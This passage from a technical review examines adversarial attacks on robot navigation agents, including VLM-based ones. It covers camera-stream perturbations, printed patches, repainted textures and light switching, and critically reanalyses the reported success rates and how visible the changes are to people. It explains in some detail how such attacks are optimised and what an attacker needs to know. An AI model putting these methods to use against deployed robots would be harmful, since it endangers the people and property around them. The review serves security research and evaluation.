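| Brightness shift | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black mask over part of the view | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

HAMT's SPL fell from 57.69% to 29.35% under AdvNav, and its average distance from the goal rose from 3.94 m to 6.05 m. MapGPT's SPL fell from 61.12% to 18.00% with Qwen3-VL and from 39.91% to 4.71% with GPT-4V.

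AdvNav's advantage over the mask on HAMT is 11 points. SPL can't exceed the success rate, so HAMT must have completed at least 1,355 episodes with clean images, and 11 points is far more than chance variation across that many. The results for single buildings are less reliable. AdvNav's 100% in one building could come from only six episodes, since six would be enough to produce the mask's score of exactly 50% there and Gaussian noise's 33.33%.

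HAMT is more robust than MapGPT to noise but less robust to a mask. The agents' designs may explain this, but Li and Jiang didn't investigate the cause. They also don't state the value of ε, so it isn't clear whether the perturbations were equally strong. They do report that AdvNav's images were perceptually closest to the originals.

### Which parts of the search matter?

To find out, Li and Jiang switched off parts of the search and attacked HAMT again on a sample of 165 instructions. The counts in the last column are based on a total of 94 episodes completed with clean images, which is consistent with all the percentages.

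| Version of the search | ASR | Failed episodes out of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 23.40% | 22 |
| Trajectory score only | 30.85% | 29 |
| Action score only | 45.74% | 43 |
| Both scores, no step-by-step adjustment of the perturbation | 26.60% | 25 |
| Both scores, one fixed texture | 38.30% | 36 |
| Full method | 47.87% | 45 |

Random Perlin textures account for almost half of the full method's attack success rate. Most of the rest depends on the action score, which is the feedback an outside attacker is least likely to have. Adding the trajectory score to the action score made the agent fail only two more episodes, too few to support the claim that the method needs both scores.

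A difference of several points can easily arise by chance in samples this small. The search with one fixed texture reached 38.30% here but 33.71% in another sample, apparently with the same settings. In that second sample, increasing the number of textures per round from 10 to 12 lowered the ASR from 47.19% to 42.70%, although a larger search should do at least as well. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) found similar swings without an attacker when it blurred a growing share of the images in an agent's memory. The success rate of one model, DualVLN, was 42.54% with 30% of the images blurred, 50.75% with 40%, and 21.64% with 90%.

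Li and Jiang also compared AdvNav with NES applied to Perlin noise. They report failure rates of 47.87% for AdvNav and 39.33% for NES, but these percentages seem to come from samples of different sizes. In what seems to be the matching sample of 89 completed episodes, AdvNav caused 42 failures and NES caused 35. This suggests that AdvNav's search is only slightly better. However, the NES patterns left the agent further from the goal on average, at 6.04 m compared with 5.52 m for AdvNav.

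### Would any noise have done the job?

AdvNav may have no real advantage over tuned Gaussian noise on MapGPT. The noise attack tunes only the mean and strength of the noise, not the change to each pixel, but it still made MapGPT fail 76.92% of episodes with GPT-4V and 58.76% with Qwen3-VL. Failure rates under AdvNav were 10 and 7 points higher, respectively. Each percentage comes from fewer than 100 completed episodes, so the standard error of both differences is about 7 points.

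Navigation agents also fail under noise that nobody tuned to attack them. *FlowDec* (2026) reports that synthetic shot noise, which imitates the random grain of a camera sensor, cut the success rate of a navigation agent built on a language model by nearly half. In *NavTrust* (2026), Gaussian noise in the depth images reduced one agent's success rate from 50% to 2% and another's from 50% to 0%. Much of the result for MapGPT therefore probably reflects a general weakness to poor images, which is a serious fault in a robot but isn't specific to adversarial attacks.

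On HAMT, by contrast, the choice of pattern clearly matters. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) tested it under five ordinary image faults and found that low lighting harmed it least and speckle noise most. Even under speckle noise, its SPL was 46.02%, close to the 47.48% it scored under Li and Jiang's tuned Gaussian noise. AdvNav reduced its SPL to 29.35%.

### Would the agent sometimes have failed anyway?

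A language model can give different answers to the same images on different runs. If the search counts an attack as successful as soon as one altered episode fails, it may be counting one of the agent's own occasional failures, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. If q is the chance of failing any one attempt, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten episodes per round, attacks on HAMT took about 68 attempts on average.

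| Chance of failing one attempt without an attack | 10 attempts | 68 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 97% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails only 1% of the time could therefore appear to fail 87% of its episodes because of a perturbation that does nothing. This problem doesn't affect agents that always take the highest-scoring move, because they always follow the same route when given the same images. If HAMT chose its moves that way in these tests, the problem doesn't affect its result.

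Li and Jiang don't report repeated clean runs of MapGPT. Their table gives an ASR of 0% for no attack, but this is true by definition and doesn't show that the agent would succeed a second time. The other percentages suggest that the clean results varied. With GPT-4V, the ASR for AdvNav fits 55 failures among 63 completed episodes, the ASR for the mask fits 20 among 73, and the ASR for the brightness shift fits 42 among 76. No single number of completed episodes out of 165 fits all three percentages. Either MapGPT completed different episodes in each clean run, or the comparisons used different samples.

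Chance failures alone are unlikely to explain AdvNav's ASR of 87.30% with GPT-4V and 65.96% with Qwen3-VL, though they may have inflated both. The mask reached only 27.40% and 17.78%, and some of those failures must be due to the mask itself. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the mask's search had the same number of attempts and counted failures the same way, in which case chance failures would have raised its ASR too.

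A direct test would replay each finished pattern several times, alongside the same number of clean runs and of runs with random patterns of equal strength. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used similarly careful controls to test whether a patch's effects on a VLA outlast the patch. They compared the attack with clean runs, with a random patch that hides as much of the view, with errors as large as those the attack causes, and with errors that always point the same way. The effects persisted after they removed the patch.

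### What the attacker still has to know

AdvNav's attacker must know the correct move at every step and the probability of each available move to calculate the action score. MapGPT's normal answer contains no probabilities, and Li and Jiang don't explain how they obtained them from GPT-4V. The trajectory score requires the goal's position and the length of the shortest path.

An attacker who could see only where a robot went would not have the action score. In the HAMT tests, the search without this score caused 29 failures out of 94, compared with 22 for random search. The attacker in those tests could still restart the same episode from the same position up to 200 times, which is easy in a simulator but hard to do unnoticed with someone else's robot.

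An attacker who bought the same robot could run the trials in private, but would then have to insert the pattern into the victim's video stream. The search also fits each pattern to a single instruction and route, and Li and Jiang didn't test whether a pattern found for one journey works on another.

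## Can the change be made in the surroundings instead of the camera image?

Changing the surroundings works in simulators, where researchers have made agents fail by repainting furniture, sticking a patch on the object the agent is looking for, and changing the room lighting. None of these attacks requires access to the robot's video stream. There is much less evidence from real robots.

### What a printed patch has to survive

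An attacker who hangs a paper patch on a wall cannot set every pixel value directly, as they could by altering the camera image. They control only the patch, while the robot's position, the lighting and the camera determine which pixels it covers and what colours those pixels record.

Distance alone makes a big difference to a patch's effect. In this invented example, a 30 cm square patch hangs in front of a camera with 256 × 256 pixels and a 90° field of view. The network has the weights from the earlier linear example (0.0005 or −0.0005 for each pixel value), and "forward" again leads by 0.6. The patch can change each pixel value it covers by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

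| Distance | Size in the image, head-on | Size from 60° to the side | Largest shift in the margin, head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 38 × 38 pixels | 19 × 38 pixels | 1.11 |
| 2 m | 19 × 19 pixels | 10 × 19 pixels | 0.28 |
| 5 m | 8 × 8 pixels | 4 × 8 pixels | 0.04 |

At 1 m the patch could flip the command, but at 2 m it couldn't, because it covers a quarter as many pixels. Even the 1 m figure overstates the patch's effect, because it assumes that every printed point has the right colour for the pixel it lands on. If the robot turns by 10°, an object in the middle of the picture moves about 23 pixels sideways, and each printed point lands on a pixel with a different weight. Real image networks respond to a feature in much the same way wherever it appears, which helps the attacker, but the feature's size and angle still change.

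Pan and colleagues list three more problems from their physical test. The camera adds noise and shifts the colours. A printer can't produce every colour, and the colours on paper differ from those in the file. It is hard to mount a patch at exactly the intended place and angle, and furniture may then hide part of it. According to *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, changing viewpoints and complex surroundings limited the early attacks on navigation agents in real-world settings.

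### Fitting one pattern to many views

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which means computing a pattern that works on average over many conditions. For a patch P in a scene S, the attacker looks for the maximum of

E_v [ L( f( R(S, P, v) ), y ) ]

where v is a camera position, R is the renderer that draws the view, f is the network, and L is its loss for the correct output y. The attacker renders the patch from a set of positions, computes the gradient for each picture, and changes the patch in the direction of the average. Random brightness, rotation or partial covering can go into the same average. The renderer has to be differentiable, as in Yang and colleagues' attack on HAMT, unless the attacker estimates the gradient from queries.

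The resulting pattern is a compromise between views. Suppose each printed point has an equally strong effect in every view, but the direction of the effect varies at random from view to view. If the attacker chooses each point to suit the majority of views, the average shift per view is half of the single-view maximum with three views, and only 18% of it with 20. Views in a real room are more alike than this assumes, so the real loss should be smaller.

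### Repainting what the agent looked at

This line of research began with agents that walk through a simulated house to answer a question about it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe *Adversarial Attacks for Embodied Agents* as the first study of adversarial attacks on embodied agents in dynamic environments.

Their attack uses gradients to estimate how much each of the agent's recent views contributed to the correct answer. It then selects the three most important views and alters every object that appears in them. When the agent was asked which room a chessboard was in, the attack changed the sofa and the laptop, because they reveal that the room is a living room.

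For each object, Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over five viewpoints spread over a half circle 1 m away. No pixel value in the rendered picture could change by more than 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. They computed one set of changes to make the agent answer wrongly and another to make it stop walking. The table compares these with MeshAdv, an earlier attack designed for still 3D scenes.

| Start | Correct answers, no attack | MeshAdv | Liu and colleagues | Progress to target, no attack | Progress, Liu and colleagues |
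|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps away | 50.23% | 16.07% | 6.17% | 0.10 m | 0.09 m |
| 30 steps away | 44.19% | 15.34% | 4.26% | 0.45 m | −0.39 m |
| 50 steps away | 39.94% | 13.11% | 3.42% | 1.86 m | 0.10 m |

The attack had a large effect on the answers at every distance. Its effect on movement was visible mainly in the longest journeys, because in shorter ones the agent hardly got closer to its target even without the attack.

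Part of the drop in correct answers could come from poor image quality alone. In a separate test with 110 questions in five houses, the agent answered 22.14% correctly under random Gaussian noise and 5.67% under the attack. The noise evidently reduced accuracy too, but the attack's computed changes reduced it considerably more.

The changes also kept working when the agent's task changed. Accuracy was 8% to 10% when the researchers asked a different question about the same object, and 7% to 8% when the agent started from a different place. At 30 steps away, altering textures reduced accuracy to 4.26%, while altering shapes under the same limit reduced it only to 27.14%.

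Liu and colleagues computed the alterations with a differentiable renderer, then loaded the altered houses into the dataset's original renderer. The attack still worked, but less well. They suggest this is because saving the scenes lost some detail and the two renderers draw the same scene slightly differently. If changing the renderer weakens the attack, printing and photographing the textures would probably weaken it further. Liu and colleagues proposed a real-world test with 3D printing or projectors but didn't run one.

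### A patch on the goal object

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* that replacing or repainting whole objects is expensive. They instead designed a patch to stick on the object that the agent has to find. They target a modular ObjectGoal agent in Habitat that relies on Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines and names the objects in a picture. The patch is meant to make Mask R-CNN miss the goal object, so that the agent never marks it on its map.

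The attacker places virtual cameras in circles of different sizes around the object and keeps the views from which the detector normally recognises it. PGD then raises the detector's loss over these views. The term for naming the object has a weight of 0.7 in that loss, and three terms for finding and outlining it have weights of 0.1 each.

Each point on the patch has an opacity as well as a colour, to make the patch less conspicuous. Chen and colleagues compute the colours first, keeping the opacity constant, and then compute the opacity. They warn that optimising both at once can produce conflicting gradients.

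They tested the detector on one television, seen from many sides:

| What covers the television | Views in which the detector missed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.01% |
| Patch with random colours | 29.75% |
| Patch fitted to one view | 74.38% |
| Whole-object texture, by Liu and colleagues' method | 85.12% |
| Patch fitted to 20 views | 89.26% |
| Patch fitted to 20 views, opacity included | 98.35% |

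Random colours account for about 11 points of the increase, so nearly all of the effect comes from computing the colours. Fitting the patch to 20 views instead of one added another 15 points.

Chen and colleagues state that these percentages come from 100 views that they hadn't used to compute the patch. But all six percentages match a whole number of views out of 121 (119 for the largest), and none matches a whole number out of 100. The test may therefore have included the 20 views used to compute the patch. This would hardly affect the main result, because even if both remaining detections were among 100 new views, the detector would have missed the television in 98% of them.

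The agent's journeys suffered much less than the detector did:

| Goal object | SR, no attack | SR, whole-object texture | SR, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.00% | 100.00% | 60.00% | 63.03% | 14.81% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.50% | 62.50% | 26.60% | 7.98% |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% | 55.83% | 46.44% |
| Chair | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.33% | 65.18% | 47.12% |
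| Sofa | 100.00% | 100.00% | 78.57% | 57.28% | 42.19% |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 75.00% | 56.25% | 43.32% | 27.42% |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% | 51.87% | 30.99% |

The sample seems to be smaller than stated here too. Chen and colleagues report 100 episodes per object, but the success rates are not all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 episodes. The smallest samples that fit the reported rates are 16 episodes for the plant and the toilet, 17 for the bed and 14 for the sofa, while 15 and 18 would fit the television and the chair. Multiples of these numbers would also fit, but it would be a coincidence if every success count shared a factor with its sample size. The six samples add up to 96, so the 100 episodes may have been the total for all objects.

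The agent appears to have completed 91 episodes without an attack and 70 with the patch. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for single objects is weak. For the sofa, the drop was only three episodes. The whole-object texture caused ten extra failures, nine of them with the plant. Chen and colleagues also used only one building per object, so a different television in a different room might have given a different result.

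### Missed in almost every view, but still found

The agent found the television in 60% of episodes even though the patch hid it from the detector in 98% of views. With the whole-object texture, the detector missed the television in 85% of views, but the agent still found it in every episode.

An agent walking around a house gets many chances to see its goal, and it may need only a few good detections to put the goal on its map. If one detection were enough and each view were an independent chance, the probability of finding the television would rise quickly:

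| Share of views in which the detector misses | After 10 views | After 20 views | After 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.12% | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 98.35% | 15% | 28% | 81% |

Consecutive views are similar, so the detector tends to miss the object several times in a row, and the real chances rise more slowly than this. The path lengths still support the explanation. The agent often found the television, but took longer paths to reach it. Its average credit per successful episode, which is SPL divided by SR, fell from 0.63 to 0.25. A credit of 0.25 corresponds to a path four times as long as the shortest one.

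The two tests also seem to have used different pictures. Chen and colleagues optimised the patch in the renderer Mitsuba 3 but ran the journeys in Habitat, which can't draw transparent materials. The agent therefore saw a more opaque patch than the optimised one, and the 98.35% may not apply to the patch it saw.

The paper doesn't explain why the bed's success rate didn't change. One possibility is the camera height. Its formula puts all the virtual cameras level with the centre of the object, while a robot's camera stays at a fixed height and looks down on a bed. Another possibility is that the building had a second bed without a patch.

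### Changing the light

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* argues that textures and patches like these look unlike anything in people's homes, so an agent's mistakes on them have limited practical relevance. Its attack changes the brightness of the room instead. The targets are SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths, and FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. Both ran in the simulator AI2-THOR, on 200 episodes of finding an object, 200 of finding an object and picking it up, and 172 of visiting every room.

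In the first version of the attack, the light stays constant during an episode. The attacker runs the whole episode twice, once with slightly brighter light and once with slightly darker light, and compares

J = Σₜ (t/T) · dₜ

where dₜ is the agent's distance from the goal at step t and T is the last step. Late distances count for more because the agent can still correct early errors. The attacker usually continues from the brightness with the higher J, sometimes tries the opposite direction, and stops as soon as the agent fails an episode.

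The second version also switches the light on and off. At each step, the attacker calculates what the agent would do with the light on and with it off, and flips the switch if that would turn the agent further away from the goal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per episode. For comparison, it includes wall textures that a genetic search selected without access to the model's weights.

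| Agent and task | Random steady light | Wall textures | Chosen steady light | With random switching | With timed switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.23% | 54.90% | 60.38% | 85.85% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, find and pick up | 75.00% | 87.50% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.75% | 50.62% | 52.44% | 69.51% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.20% | 37.57% | 47.27% | 47.88% | 52.73% |
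| FLaRe, find and pick up | 17.27% | 53.98% | 68.81% | 74.31% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.08% | 45.53% | 57.48% | 70.08% | 74.80% |

The highest ASRs depend on unlimited switching, and a lamp that can flash at any step is unlike ordinary household lighting. When SPOC had to find an object, three switches per episode gave an ASR of 65.09%, only five points more than a steady light. FLaRe's pick-up task was an exception, since a single switch raised the ASR from 68.81% to 84.40%. Careful timing also helped most on that task. When SPOC visited rooms, the difference between timed and random switching was small enough to come from a single episode.

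As with MapGPT, repeated attempts in the steady-light tests can pick up the agent's own occasional failures. SPOC seems to vary from run to run. The percentages for its object search fit 99 to 106 episodes completed in normal light, depending on the test, although the episodes were the same. The attacker gets several attempts at each episode, while the random steady light gets one. A fair control would rerun each episode equally often without changing the light, but the study doesn't report one.

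The study's preliminary experiment doesn't clearly show that brightness matters, either. SPOC's success rate differed by almost ten percentage points between the best and worst of 21 brightness levels, with no steady trend. With 200 episodes per level, a rate near 50% can have a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so chance could account for most of that gap. The 100% figure for SPOC's pick-up task is also weak evidence, because the percentages in that row could come from as few as eight completed episodes.

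The attacker needs the goal's position, the agent's position and heading, and a way to test how the agent would react to a light before turning it on, but not the model's weights. A simulator provides all of these. In someone else's house, the attacker would need a copy of the agent and an accurate model of the rooms.

A test on a physical robot, with no attacker, suggests that poor light can stop an agent. In this laboratory test for *NavTrust*, an agent with only a colour camera failed to reach its goal when its images were dark and noisy, while an agent that also used depth images reached it in 50 steps.

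### A printed patch and a toy robot

Pan and colleagues describe their 2022 test as the first adversarial attack on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning. The robot was an Anki Vector, a small toy with a camera. It had learned to drive around a closed playground without hitting anything, and it could go forward, turn left or turn right.

The attacker chose the worst command for the robot's current view and computed an image that made that command more likely. To prepare for imperfect mounting, the attacker applied the image through random rectangular masks during the computation, so that any part of it might work alone, and randomly varied its contrast, brightness and rotation. The researchers then printed the image, placed a cut-out piece in front of the robot, and tested five positions and 50 viewing angles between −60° and 60°.

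| Position of the patch | ASR, computed with gradients | ASR, computed from queries |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The patch worked best when it was directly in front of the robot. Access to the gradients helped only slightly, so an attacker who could query the policy was almost as dangerous as one who had its weights.

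Pan and colleagues don't report how often the robot chose the target command with no patch, or with a harmless sheet of paper in the same place. If any strange object confused the robot into choosing at random among its three commands, it would pick the target command a third of the time, which is close to the results for the left and right positions. The 50% and 55% for the front position are harder to explain this way. The ASR also seems to count single decisions rather than journeys, so it doesn't show how often the robot would have crashed.

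### Later trials on real robots

The strongest later result on a real navigating robot comes from an attack on the camera stream. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) attacked an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot controlled by a diffusion policy. Such a policy uses the camera image to refine random numbers into a short series of movements. They used the policy's weights to compute four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. An operator then watched the robot and switched between the patches with a keyboard.

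Each patch covered 25% of the image and could change a pixel value by up to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. The patches pushed the real robot's movement in the intended direction in 74.5% to 97.3% of tests, depending on how the policy generated its movements. The operators reached their chosen targets every time, because they could correct any patch that didn't work as intended. However, software inserted the patch at the same place in every frame, while a patch on a wall would change size and position in the image as the robot moved.

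An attacker can also keep a patch in view by moving it along with the victim. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, mounted printed patches on a drone. In physical flights, that drone led away a second drone that was supposed to follow a person. Sun and colleagues' car with a screen on the back works similarly.

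Readable signs have also redirected real vehicles. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a highest success rate of at least 87% on a robotic vehicle controlled by a vision-language model. The attack works through the sign's words, but the sign's design also affects whether it succeeds. In one driving example, a "Proceed" sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another.

Printed patches have been tested more on robot arms. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a patch on the wall made an arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials, so ordinary mistakes are an unlikely explanation. The patch had been computed to allow for changes in perspective and printed colour. A simpler attack succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, but with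 so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

Partial covering doesn't necessarily stop a patch. *TRAP* (2026) reports that a patch used as a tablecloth still worked after the researchers added, removed or moved objects on top of it. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) replaces the flat print with a 3D object that draws the arm towards itself and so stays in the camera's view. However, *When Robots Obey the Patch* notes that a real robot's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a wrong decision. An arm works close to the patch for the whole task, while a navigating robot may pass it in a few seconds.

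There seems to be no published trial of a printed patch against a physical robot that follows route instructions. Such a trial would need many runs without the patch for comparison, because these robots often fail anyway. In Wang and colleagues' real-world tests, an agent that divided the task into levels succeeded only 51% of the time, and a colour-only agent succeeded 22% of the time. A robot with the lower success rate would fail ten runs in a row about 8% of the time without any patch.

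## Can people see the changes?

Anyone in the room can see a printed patch on the wall, but a change to the robot's camera stream is visible only to someone watching that stream. A change can also go unnoticed because it is too faint to see, because it looks harmless, or because nobody is looking. Researchers often call their perturbations imperceptible, but none of the four navigation studies examined below tested whether people could see them. Tests with other images suggest that people usually miss changes of 4/255 or less and that many notice changes of 16/255.

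### Small to the eye, large to the network

A budget of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 0.8% of the range from black to white, and a budget of 8/255 by up to 3.1%. The change in light is larger, because screens don't convert pixel values into light in equal steps. On a typical screen, raising a mid-grey value of 128 by 2 increases the light by about 3.5%, and raising it by 8 increases the light by about 14%.

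The contrast threshold is the smallest difference in brightness that a viewer can detect. It is around 1% for two large plain areas side by side in good conditions. If an attacker brightened half of a blank wall by two levels, a careful viewer might just make out the edge. The threshold is many times higher for very fine patterns, because the eye blurs neighbouring points together.

Many adversarial patterns are very fine, with one pixel slightly brighter and the next slightly darker. These changes nearly cancel when the eye blurs them together, but they add up in the network, as in the earlier linear example, because the attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of that pixel's weight.

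Texture also hides changes, an effect known as masking. On a patterned carpet, neighbouring pixels already differ by far more than eight levels, so a change of a few levels is hard to pick out. The same perturbation is easier to see on white walls, which are common in an indoor robot's camera images.

### Why ε and LPIPS are only stand-ins

The budget ε limits the size of each change but not the pattern the changes form. With ε = 8, an attacker could brighten the whole image evenly, which few people would notice, or write a word across a blank wall in letters eight levels darker than the paint, which many people could read. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, state that such a limit "does not prevent individuals from detecting changes to the image".

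A small test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows how much the visibility of patterns with the same ε can differ. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attack methods, all with ε = 16. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick 20, these percentages rank the methods but don't show how many changes people would notice on their own.

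How visible the changes are also depends on where they fall. In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues added each computed pattern and, separately, its mirror image to the same photograph. The changes were exactly the same sizes in both versions, but the computed pattern made the photograph look more distorted.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to come closer to human judgement. It passes the original image x and the altered image x̃ through an image-recognition network and compares the features that the network computes at several layers:

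LPIPS(x, x̃) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x̃)) ‖²

Here fₗ stands for the features at layer l, scaled to a standard length, and wₗ for the LPIPS weights, which were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. A score of zero means the features are identical.

LPIPS is useful for comparing two alterations of the same image, but there is no agreed score below which a change is invisible. It also relies on a neural network, so an adversarial pattern may make the score too high or too low.

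### What people notice when they look for changes

*Pushing the Frontier* also includes a more direct test, in which people labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They spotted 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. At ε = 8 they also mislabelled more of the clean images. These errors matter because someone who labelled 27% of all the images "perturbed" at random would also spot about 27% of the altered ones.

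Showing the two versions together avoids this problem, since someone who guesses will be right half the time. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used 30 pairs of face photographs at each of three budgets and asked volunteers which photograph in each pair was altered. At 4/255 they did no better than chance. At 8/255 they chose correctly 60.8% of the time, but results varied widely between people, so some probably saw the changes well. At 16/255 many could see them. The results could be different for a cluttered room, because smooth skin hides little and people know what faces should look like.

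Attackers can also make a patch hard to see by choosing its position and colours carefully. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered and clean images side by side. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs with a patch designed to be inconspicuous and in 94.5% of pairs with a more ordinary patch. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% isn't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing in the face test. Some people who answered "both clean" might have chosen correctly if forced to pick one.

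Larger studies have better designs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people online and showed them each picture in five versions, one clean and four altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Researchers can therefore compare how often people call the clean version altered with how often they correctly identify the altered version at each budget. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for testing alterations that have no ε limit. Participants rate 106 images, including six attention checks, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". This design would suit recoloured furniture or unusual lighting, where the question is how natural the scene looks.

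### Can a change affect people who still recognise the object?

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether patterns computed to fool networks also mislead people. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small effect is easier to measure.

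The researchers computed each pattern on ten image networks, after adding a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They chose a perturbation size of ε = 32, about 12.5% of the range of pixel values, which people could notice on the screen. As a control, they added the same pattern upside down, so that any loss of image quality would be about the same.

Veerabadran's team, which includes Elsayed and all six of his co-authors, reports what appears to be the same experiment. People chose the wrong answer more often with the computed pattern than with the flipped one, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In another test, 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and they made errors 13.5% of the time with the computed pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. The team acknowledges that some of the effect may come from the pattern covering important details that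 a flipped pattern would leave visible.

They therefore ran three more experiments, each with almost 400 participants, using smaller changes (between ε = 2 and ε = 16) and no time limit. In one of them, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. If people had preferred the less distorted image, they would have chosen the same version for both questions.

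At ε = 2, people's choices matched the direction of the alteration 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with ε. On the same kind of choice, the choices of a network that the attackers hadn't used to compute the pattern matched that direction 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when they classified single altered images, even at ε = 16.

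Such changes can therefore affect people, but the effect appears mainly when people have to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and they still recognise what the pictures show. People didn't have to choose a route in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether an altered view of a corridor would affect a person's sense of direction.

Researchers disagree more about whether people can predict how a network will label a plainly visible pattern. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often do this for images designed to fool a network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and that it fell to near chance after controlling for details such as which images were used and which answers people could choose from. The remaining agreement seemed to come from guesses based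 on superficial features such as colour. Someone who sees a strange patch on a wall may therefore be unable to tell how a robot will classify it.

### How visible are the changes in the navigation attacks?

| Study | Stated size of the change | Evidence on visibility | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Root mean square of 0.5 (colour) and 0.03 (depth) | None apart from the size | None |
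| Islam and colleagues | No fixed limit per pixel | PSNR, SSIM and example pictures | None |
| Li and Jiang | No value given for ε | LPIPS and example pictures | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Starting opacity of 0.6 | Example pictures | None |

Ying and colleagues' attack has a budget of 0.5, which limits the root-mean-square change per colour value. They don't state the scale of the colour values, so the changes could be far too small to see or impossible to miss.

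| Scale of the colour values | Root-mean-square change in grey levels | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 to 1 | 127.5 | 50% |

On a scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 turns mid-grey into pure black or white, so the pattern would obscure most of the scene. The 0 to 255 scale seems more likely, because Habitat normally supplies colour images as whole numbers in that range and the released agents divide them by 255 inside the network. If Ying and colleagues added the pattern before that division, as their formula π(a | s + δ) suggests, the change averaged half a grey level. This is only an inference, so their colour results are not good evidence that an invisible change can stop a navigation agent.

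Even on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget doesn't guarantee that the pattern is invisible, because it doesn't limit individual pixels. An attacker could change only 1% of the values, by five levels each. It also seems hard to make the proposed sensor sticker faint enough to alter the picture by only half a grey level.

Depth values in Habitat normally run from 0 to 1, so the depth budget of 0.03 would be 3% of the range. People don't see depth readings unless software displays them as a picture.

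Islam and colleagues describe their altered map pictures as "visually indistinguishable" from the originals. They support this with two standard measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average size of the change:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averaged 42.86 dB for pictures altered to match another picture and 40.45 dB for those altered to match a text. These values correspond to changes of about 1.8 and 2.4 grey levels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas, and equals 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.975 and 0.962, respectively.

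Changes of this average size are probably invisible to most people if they are spread over the whole picture. In the face test, viewers did no better than chance when changes were limited to four levels. But the average can be small even when one spot has visibly changed, since changing 1% of the values by 18 levels gives the same PSNR as changing all of them by 1.8. Islam and colleagues also print pairs of pictures for readers to compare, but the description "visually indistinguishable", though plausible, has not been tested with viewers.

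### Visible but innocent-looking

AdvNav's pattern looks like haze or dust on the lens and lowers the contrast of edges and other structures. Li and Jiang don't give a value for ε or the strength of a single texture, so readers can't work out how strong the finished pattern is.

The evidence on visibility is a set of LPIPS scores printed on example views from two scenes. AdvNav scored lower, meaning closer to the original, than a brightness shift, Gaussian noise or a black mask. Scoring lower than the mask shows little, because a black mask is easy to see. A smooth haze may also get a low LPIPS score because it leaves most edges in place, even if the picture looks noticeably greyer. An operator might well notice AdvNav's pattern and clean the lens, thinking it was dirty.

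Chen and colleagues use a partly transparent patch. If o is the opacity, p the colour of the patch and s the colour of the surface, the visible colour is

o · p + (1 − o) · s

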